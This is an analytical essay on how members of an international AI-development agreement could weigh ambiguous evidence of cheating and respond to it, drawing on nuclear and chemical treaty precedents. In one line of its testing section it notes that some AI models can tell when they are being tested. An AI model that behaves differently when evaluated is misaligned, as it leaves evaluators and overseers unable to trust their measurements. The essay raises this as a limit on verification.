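The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members. Five of them (Iraq, North Korea, Syria, Libya and Iran) ran secret nuclear programmes in breach of it, a base rate of about 3%. This rate includes only the states that were caught, sometimes by luck. Inspectors exposed Iraq's programme because Iraq had lost a war, and Syria's reactor apparently came to light through stolen files.

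Many of the 190 members also had no nuclear industry or no enemy worth arming against, so they are a poor comparison for a suspected state. If only 40 members had both the means and a reason to cheat, and half of the cheats escaped notice, the base rate would be 10 in 40, or 25%. Both assumptions are guesses, but neither is extreme, and the choice of prior changes the answer a great deal.

| Prior | After evidence with a ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
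|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 13% | 38% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 25% | 40% | 63% | 87% |

Inspectors would do best to estimate how much more or less likely the evidence would be if the accused state were insincere than if it were acting in good faith. Each government could then combine that estimate with its own prior view of the state. This would let two governments see whether they disagree about the evidence or only about how far they trusted the state beforehand.

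The known cases also make cheating look easier to spot than it is. These states were all caught, and nearly all of them showed several signs at once. A careful cheat would show few signs and would be missing from the table, so an analyst who learned from the table alone would be too quick to clear a state with few signs. Cases from countries whose governments fell for reasons unrelated to cheating help correct this, because the new government may open the old one's files whether or not inspectors had suspected anything. In Libya and Syria, chemical weapons that the old governments had never declared came to light after those governments fell.

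Analysts should count a state's history only once when estimating whether it is cheating. North Korea's false declaration of 1992 justified strong initial suspicion of the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, but an analyst should not then have used it again as a reason to read an ambiguous satellite image as a reactor. American analysts double-counted Iraq's history in this way.

High stakes can also distort the prior. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) observes that the more a technology could do, the harder governments find it to set worst cases aside. The American fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, never went away. The damage a violation would do should affect how members respond to a given probability, but it is not evidence that a violation has happened. Higher stakes matter to the prior only because a state with more to gain has more reason to cheat. Under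 a halt to AI development, the United States and China would both have a strong reason to cheat and the means to do it, so a prior near 25% is easier to defend than one near 3%.

### The same signs in an AI agreement

No state has yet cheated on an AI agreement with inspections, so the parallels in this table are inferences from the treaty cases. The word "inference" also marks innocent explanations without a published source.

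| Possible sign | Nearest treaty parallel | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory does not match production records | South Africa's uranium balance | Resale, breakage, poor records (inference) |
| Unexplained power and cooling | The pipes at Al Kibar | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, hospitals |
| Researchers stop publishing | Soviet closed cities | Trade secrets; obeying a ban on research (inference) |
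| Refused inspection of a data centre | North Korea's waste sites | Trade secrets; lawful military work (inference) |
| Capabilities beyond what declared training explains | North Korea's plutonium samples | Better algorithms or data |

A gap in the chip accounts, or in the records of how the chips were used, means little until inspectors know how large a gap honest owners usually have. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre proves how its chips were used for enough of the time that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that the basic version of a related way of auditing AI companies' records is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

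If an audit of an owner with a million H100-equivalents had a 6% error in its count of chip-hours, the error could hide the work of 60,000 chips. Running at 40% of full speed, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 48 days. A 5% gap in chip-hours would therefore be poor evidence of cheating, and a clean audit would not rule out a large secret training run.

High power use has many innocent explanations. An AI data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that so do smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals. The US government has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave outsiders unsure who uses it, because companies sometimes keep their rental deals secret.

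Base rates matter even more when inspectors search a whole country. Suppose it has 1,000 ordinary sites with a heavy, steady power load and one hidden AI data centre. A screening method that flags 90% of hidden data centres and 1% of ordinary sites has a likelihood ratio of 90, but it would still flag about ten ordinary sites. Any one flagged site would therefore have only about an 8% chance of being the hidden data centre, which is high enough to justify a visit but far too low to support an accusation.

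A lack of published research is harder to interpret. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the IAEA already collects scientific literature to look for undeclared nuclear work, and thinks inspectors could monitor AI research in the same way. But AI companies have become secretive even without a treaty. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and Google detailed research on scaling in 2022. It describes renewed disclosure as a return to old norms.

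Whether it is suspicious for researchers to stop publishing depends on the terms of the agreement. Under Plan A, stopping would itself be a violation. Under a ban on frontier research, Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, so most researchers would stop publishing because they were complying. A better sign of cheating under a ban would be a group of researchers who all leave their jobs, move to the same town and stop travelling.

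Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that members could treat a state's refusal to open a data centre or otherwise cooperate as a sign of a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. They suggest that members could also make refusal an offence in its own right. Such a rule would spare the treaty body a long argument about motives. But it would not make the refusing state any more likely to be hiding a violation, and an honest state may have good reasons to refuse.

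Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, traces the problem to 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were valuable because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty that followed left out underground tests. Daley argues that AI makes the problem worse, because better tools for analysing what inspectors collect will detect more violations and also reveal more secrets.

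Inspectors can learn more from a refusal if they ask for less access. Suppose that 20% of cheats would refuse a visit to a military data centre, and so would 10% of honest states, because the visit would expose lawful secrets. A cheat is then twice as likely as an honest state to refuse, so if inspectors had put the probability that a state was cheating at 10%, a refusal would raise it only to 18%. If they asked only to install a sealed power meter, perhaps 1% of honest states would refuse. If 20% of cheats still did, a cheat would be 20 times as likely to refuse, and a refusal would raise the probability from 10% to 69%. Baker and colleagues discuss several monitoring methods designed to protect confidential information, though engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of them.

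An unexpectedly capable model is the sign most specific to AI. If a member declares a training run of 10^24 FLOP and the model performs as if it had used ten times as much, the member may have hidden most of the training, or it may have more efficient methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold advantage is about two years of progress, a remarkable but possible lead. Where the agreement bans research into such methods, having them would reveal a different violation.

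Scher says test results can only show that further investigation is needed. Researchers are still poor at predicting what a given amount of training will produce, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Inspectors also need access to the model, so testing cannot catch a project that a state keeps entirely secret.

### Combining the signs

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" ways to verify an AI agreement. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work. Independence would make the combination powerful, but a state that misleads its own programme's staff, as the Soviet Union did, can defeat interviews and whistleblower schemes together. Scher suggests following the American financial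 regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Under an AI agreement, such rewards could attract people who invent stories, as Curveball did, so any reward should be paid only after inspectors have confirmed the claim.

Forged evidence may also become a bigger problem. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, predicts that AI will flood intelligence services with disinformation and noise, and concludes that human sources will matter more. If that prediction is right, ten matching documents or images of unknown origin may deserve no more weight than one.

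Signs from separate sources can still have a single innocent cause. Five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a prior of 10% to 96%. But if the agreement permits some secret military work, one lawful project could take chips off the civilian register, draw unexplained power, silence its researchers, keep inspectors out and produce a surprisingly good model. If such projects were common, the five signs together might have a ratio of only 3, which would raise the prior to 25%. Before multiplying the ratios, analysts should look for a single innocent explanation of everything they have seen, and then for evidence it could not explain, such as chips missing from the military's own confidential accounts.

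## Acting on evidence that is strong but not conclusive

Members of an agreement often have to respond to suspected cheating before anyone can prove it. They should usually respond early to moderate evidence with steps that are easy to take and reverse, and keep drastic steps for cases that are close to certain. They need to plan these steps beforehand, because a cheating state gains from every week that governments spend arguing over their response.

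In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published the article "After Detection—What?" He argued that even excellent inspection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also doubted that governments would keep sanctions up, because the injured state might have more important business with the violator. Britain and the United States did much the same in 1990, when they complained privately about Soviet biological weapons while negotiating over Germany.

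Iklé thought that merely restoring the previous military balance was too weak a response, because a state could gain by cheating undetected and would only return to its starting position if caught. He wanted the injured states to leave the violator worse off by spending more on their own forces, even at the risk of an arms race. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if its members responded to a covert programme only by resuming their own training, since the cheat would keep whatever lead it had gained.

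In 2001, Roberts found that governments had many more ways to respond to violations than in 1961, but had rarely brought a violator back into compliance without regime change. Libya's nuclear disarmament, which began in 2003, is an exception.

### Three standards of proof

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency's board can refer a state to the UN Security Council without proof that the state has a weapon. The board need only find that inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. A state can therefore be referred just for keeping inspectors out, as North Korea was in 1993.

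In practice the board has a lot of discretion. *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context* (Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob, 2021) counts eight cases of non-compliance with safeguards since 1974 and finds no common procedure among them. In South Korea, laboratory scientists had worked with small amounts of nuclear material without authorisation, and Egypt had kept careless records. The board settled both cases without involving the Security Council. Romania and Libya had confessed to secret weapons programmes, and the board reported them to the Council "for information only".

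The OPCW team that assigns blame for chemical attacks in Syria asks whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that a particular side was responsible, which is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict. The standard suits a body that names a culprit but imposes no punishment. Governments can then decide how much more evidence they want before they act.

American reports on other countries' compliance have expressed different degrees of certainty. In January 1984, President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had almost certainly broken one treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, had probably tested a forbidden type of missile, and had likely exceeded a limit on underground nuclear tests. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar was a violation. But Congress's technology advisers concluded in 1988 that the nuclear tests were consistent with the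 limit.

Graded language is the most useful of the three for choosing a response, because a government can respond to "probably" with a mild step and to "almost certainly" with a severe one. Its weakness is that the accuser grades its own evidence. An AI agreement could instead assign the grading to its inspectors and define in advance roughly what probability each term means.

### Why nobody requests challenge inspections

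The Chemical Weapons Convention has a seemingly powerful way to settle doubts. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member governments can block an inspection only by a three-quarters vote, according to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023).

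No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ever requested a challenge inspection when *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (Trapp and Tang, 2021) examined why. A request is an open accusation, and some governments regard it as a last resort. It can lead to a vote, in an organisation that long preferred consensus, and then to sanctions that the accuser may not want. According to UNIDIR, members also feared that a failed inspection would discredit the procedure.

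Britain had a strong reason to use the procedure in 2018, after a nerve agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. It accused Russia of hiding part of its chemical weapons programme for years. But it asked the OPCW only to confirm which nerve agent the attackers had used, and by 2021 the organisation had reached no formal conclusion about Russia's compliance.

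OPCW members had an even stronger power in Syria. In 2013 the Executive Council told inspectors to visit any site that a member linked to Syria's chemical weapons, and gave itself no way to stop such a visit. No member named a site. Instead, the director-general negotiated with the Syrian government to set up two special teams, one to investigate reported attacks and the other to check Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. This got inspectors into the country quickly, but the teams' terms depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would accept.

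*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing three Syrian sites. It calls the choice of one of those sites questionable. An inspection would have given Syria some time to clean up, but it is reasonable to accept that in order to check a doubtful target.

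A request for an inspection would be less of an accusation if inspections were routine. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year without voicing a suspicion. An AI agreement could give each member a similar quota of short-notice visits. Members would then use them in quiet years too, so inspectors would have practice before a crisis.

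### A rule for deciding when to act

Members can compare the harm from acting on a false alarm, F, with the harm from missing a violation, M. If the probability that the state is cheating is q, the expected harm is (1 − q)F from acting and qM from doing nothing. Acting is therefore better when q is greater than F/(F + M).

The costs in this table are invented, with M set at 10. The third column is for a response that stops the covert programme completely, and the last is for one that prevents only half the harm.

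| Response | F | Act above | Act above, if half effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief pause of a suspected computing cluster | 1 | 9% | 17% |
| Suspension of benefits | 3 | 23% | 38% |
| Military strike | 20 | 67% | 80% |

If the members put the probability of cheating at 40%, they have enough evidence to suspend benefits but far too little for a strike. They also have good reason to seek more evidence. If inspectors would find a real programme 60% of the time, a visit that finds nothing lowers the probability to 21%, which is too low to justify a suspension. If the state instead refuses even a sealed power meter, the probability rises to 93%, using the same likelihood ratio of 20 as before.

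The rule compares each response only with doing nothing, which can make a drastic response look better than it is. At 70%, a fully effective strike has an expected loss of 6, compared with 7 for doing nothing. But a suspension that prevented only half the harm would have an expected loss of 4.4, lower than either. On these figures, a strike is the best of the three options only above 77%.

### Where the rule misleads

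Governments may agree about the evidence but disagree about F and M. In 2007 the United States and Israel accepted most of the same facts about the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar. If Washington had put M at 10 and Israel at 100, their thresholds for a strike would have been 67% and 17%. More intelligence would not necessarily have led them to agree. Governments also tend to leave out harm to other people. An honest estimate of F before the invasion of Iraq would have included Iraqi deaths.

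Many responses do not stop the programme, and some provoke retaliation. A strike with an even chance of success prevents a loss of only 5 on average, so its threshold rises from 67% to 80%. If a guilty state would then do 2 units of damage in return, the threshold rises to 87%. If it would do 5, the strike is not worth making even when the attacker is certain of guilt. Strikes can also end inspections, as they did in Iran in 2025, and leave outsiders less sure of what remains of the programme.

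The rule also ignores how the response to one case affects other states. Members that act on moderate evidence will deter some would-be cheats, but they will also make honest states more reluctant to join. This is another reason to prefer responses that members can undo. They can reverse the suspension of a state's vote, but not a strike. The OPCW gave Syria back its vote in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", as Euronews reported.

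### A ladder of responses

Baker and colleagues set out five responses to ambiguous findings under an AI agreement, in order of severity. The first is to ask the state for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from the member states. Many anomalies will have ordinary explanations, and the commission can settle them without publicity.

If doubts remain, inspectors can investigate the particular company, data centre or group of staff more closely. They might check a larger random sample of chips or interview more employees. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear plant remeasure its whole stock of material. Remeasuring is slow, and the expense gives honest operators a reason to keep good records.

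The third step is to use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. Automated checks of a data centre might ordinarily give inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. If inspectors suspect a violation, the two sides could agree to release more detail, then to let selected people examine the state's declarations, and finally to let inspectors read its code. Each stage reveals more secrets, so the state may stop cooperating before the inspectors have resolved their doubts.

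In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the state switch off some or all of its clusters while they investigate. This would stop a violation on declared chips but not on hidden ones, and Baker and colleagues warn that the economic cost could be high.

The last step is a partial penalty, or a penalty that members apply only some of the time. It is meant for a state that commits many small violations that are each too unclear to prove. Suppose each violation gains the state 1 and the full penalty is 4. If members punish only what they can prove, the state is never punished. If they impose 30% of the penalty each time, it loses 1.2 per violation and has no reason to continue. Honest states with untidy records would sometimes be penalized too, so the penalties have to be small enough to refund. Choosing at random which states to punish would impose the same average penalty but would be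 much harder to defend in public.

When the response to suspected cheating escalates in steps, a cheating state can gain time by cooperating a little at each one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that has asked the Executive Council to clarify a doubt about compliance can request a special session of all members if it has no satisfactory answer after 60 days. In that time, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could do about 20 times the computation allowed by the draft agreement's training limit. An AI agreement would need deadlines of days for each step and would have to let inspectors skip steps when the evidence is strong.

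### Secret evidence

The best evidence of a covert programme is often secret intelligence. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that governments often want to expose violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. An international body can help if it can study the intelligence and act on it without publishing it. The paper found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The agency also gained wider inspection powers after the discoveries in Iraq, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from better secrecy.

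Governments that share intelligence with inspectors gain influence over them, because they choose what to hand over. Members that cannot see the evidence have to trust those that can, and the accused state can dismiss the inspectors as another country's agents, as North Korea did in 1993. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepts that sharing is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors but considers it essential to effective verification.

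Publicising a violation can do harm even when it puts no source at risk. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that exposing violations can weaken an agreement, because other members learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by it. Governments that enforce the rules therefore publicise violations selectively. An American president who learned of a small hidden Chinese cluster might stay silent for fear that Congress would abandon the whole agreement. But silence lets the programme grow, so it makes sense only if private pressure is working.

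Protecting a source would be especially hard between the United States and China, because the government receiving the complaint would also be the one looking for the leaker. If an American agency learned of a hidden cluster from a technician who worked there, a precise question to Beijing could expose the technician. Routine inspections would also help here, because the United States could make several of its yearly visits in the same region, with only one at the suspected site.

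### Blocked votes and reluctant allies

Even when evidence is published, states may not agree on a response. In 2017, after investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed Syria for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, the OPCW's Executive Council received two opposing drafts. Russia and Iran sponsored one that questioned the investigation. The United States, Colombia, Estonia and Saudi Arabia sponsored the other, which blamed Syria and listed steps to correct its declaration. UNIDIR records that the council could not agree on any position. In nuclear cases, a single veto in the Security Council can also block a response.

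Treaty drafters can avoid some of this by letting a step go ahead unless members vote to stop it. Challenge inspections work this way, and so did the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025. But the draft AI agreement would start with only the United States and China on its council, so the accused state would hold one of the two votes. Each founder would therefore need the right to take certain steps alone, such as pausing its chip exports to the other.

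Allies may hold back for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. States that do not feel threatened rarely want to take on the burden of enforcement. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and that East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's.

Some allies also had good grounds to doubt American evidence. The yellow rain accusations had been widely disputed, and in 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan without convincing critics that the plant had made weapons. But Roberts suspects that some governments found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it. An accuser can test this by asking an ally in advance what evidence would be enough. If the ally cannot name any, weak evidence is probably not its real reason for failing to act.

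### When the model is finished before the verdict

Governments can try to remove a nuclear programme's reactor or uranium stock, but a finished AI model is easy to copy. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and graduated consequences such as tighter inspection or the loss of market access.

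Under the decision rule, the threshold for suspending benefits depends heavily on timing. Suspending them during a training run might prevent the full loss of 10, because the state could still stop. Once the state has copied the model, a suspension might prevent a loss of only 2, and the threshold rises from 23% to 60%. Members should therefore be willing to act on weaker evidence while a suspected run is under way. Waiting for a stronger case makes sense only if the evidence will improve faster than the chance to stop the run disappears. A late penalty will not remove the model, though it can still deter other states.

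### Inspections that expose secrets

Inspections can also reveal an honest state's secrets, which was the worry behind the 1963 test-ban dispute. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. The access a rival needs to judge compliance can reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where satellites cannot show whether a state is complying and the same building houses permitted and forbidden work.

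Vaynman and another colleague, Tristan Volpe, compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise from space, with biotechnology, whose dual uses hid the Soviet programme. Daley places AI data centres between the two, because they are easy to see but one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors who check that a training run stayed below its limit could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

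Daley fears a vicious circle. A state that worries about spying restricts what inspectors see, the resulting uncertainty gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access, and those demands make the state worry more about spying. A state also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems could extract from the data it hands over today.

One proposal is for monitoring systems to separate the answer about compliance from any other information, and to let the inspected state check what they collected and kept. Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. A simpler protection would be to limit how often members can demand intrusive access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council considers after each challenge inspection whether the state that requested it abused its right to do so. An AI agreement could reduce a member's inspection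 quota for making a baseless request. But a request isn't necessarily baseless because the inspection finds nothing, as the empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri in North Korea showed.

### Destroying each other's compute

Plan A would make enforcement much faster by giving each side the means to destroy the other's computing capacity. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need a steady supply of encrypted "continue" messages from the other. A government that caught its rival breaking the deal would stop the messages and destroy the data centres.

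Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that this would work. His first concern is that detection would have to be reliable and extremely fast. Plan A lets the number of chips keep growing, so he calculates that a runaway improvement in AI that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks by 2033 and perhaps a day by 2040. A state caught cheating after several days might already have finished. If not, it could have copied its models and methods elsewhere, ready to rebuild before its rivals.

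A cheating state could also resist. It might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips, or it might fly in troops to defend the data centres. Putting the data centres next to a rival makes them harder to defend, but this arrangement would be more complicated with a third power. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within reach of China but not of the United States, which would then have to rely on China to act.

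Davidson worries most about whether a government would actually attack the data centres of a country that cheated. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, but Plan A depends on the cheated side attacking despite that fear. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, China would lose its own in return. Each country would then have only a reserve of chips, sized in proportion to what it held before the deal. By Davidson's figures, China would go from having roughly half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy.

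He suggests that reliable AI systems could make the decision without human approval. This would prevent hesitation but make false alarms far more dangerous. A system that checked for violations once a day, with a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each time, would have a 31% chance of at least one within ten years. No government should accept that risk when a false alarm would destroy most of two economies.

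The "continue" messages are a better idea than the bombs. A government could withhold them for a few days while inspectors investigated, and restore them if they found nothing. Its rival would probably do the same, but a short halt on both sides is tolerable if the alarm proves false, especially in an agreement meant to slow AI down. Hospitals and banks may depend on AI by then, so the two countries should exempt chips that only run existing models. One way to do this, which Baker and colleagues mention, is to lock chips into small groups that are impractical for training. Withholding messages would not stop hidden chips that never needed them, or chips whose owner had secretly removed the lock.

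### Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgment

Daley wants members to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. Fixed triggers save time, which matters most when a training run may last only weeks. They also mean that governments do not have to make an accusation or win a vote, the two obstacles that have kept challenge inspections unused.

The case for judgment over automatic penalties is that drafters cannot foresee every honest failure. The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy all their chemical weapons by April 2012 at the latest, but it became clear that the United States and Russia would miss the deadline. An automatic penalty would have punished two states that were openly destroying their stocks. Instead, after more than a year of negotiation, the members agreed on new timetables, regular reports and visits to the destruction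 sites. UNIDIR notes that the decision hardly used the word "compliance". South Korea's unauthorised experiments could likewise have triggered an automatic rule written with North Korea in mind.

Fixed triggers therefore suit steps that do little harm and are easy to reverse. For example, if a member kept inspectors out of a declared data centre for a week, the "continue" messages for that site could stop until the member let them in, which an honest state could do at once. Inspectors would still need to be free to investigate conduct that doesn't set off a trigger, because a cheating state would learn to stay just inside the rules.

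Governments should decide on long sanctions and military action case by case. Before they decide, people who did not gather the evidence should review it, with access to the original sources. In 2003, such reviewers could have asked why nobody from the CIA had questioned Curveball.
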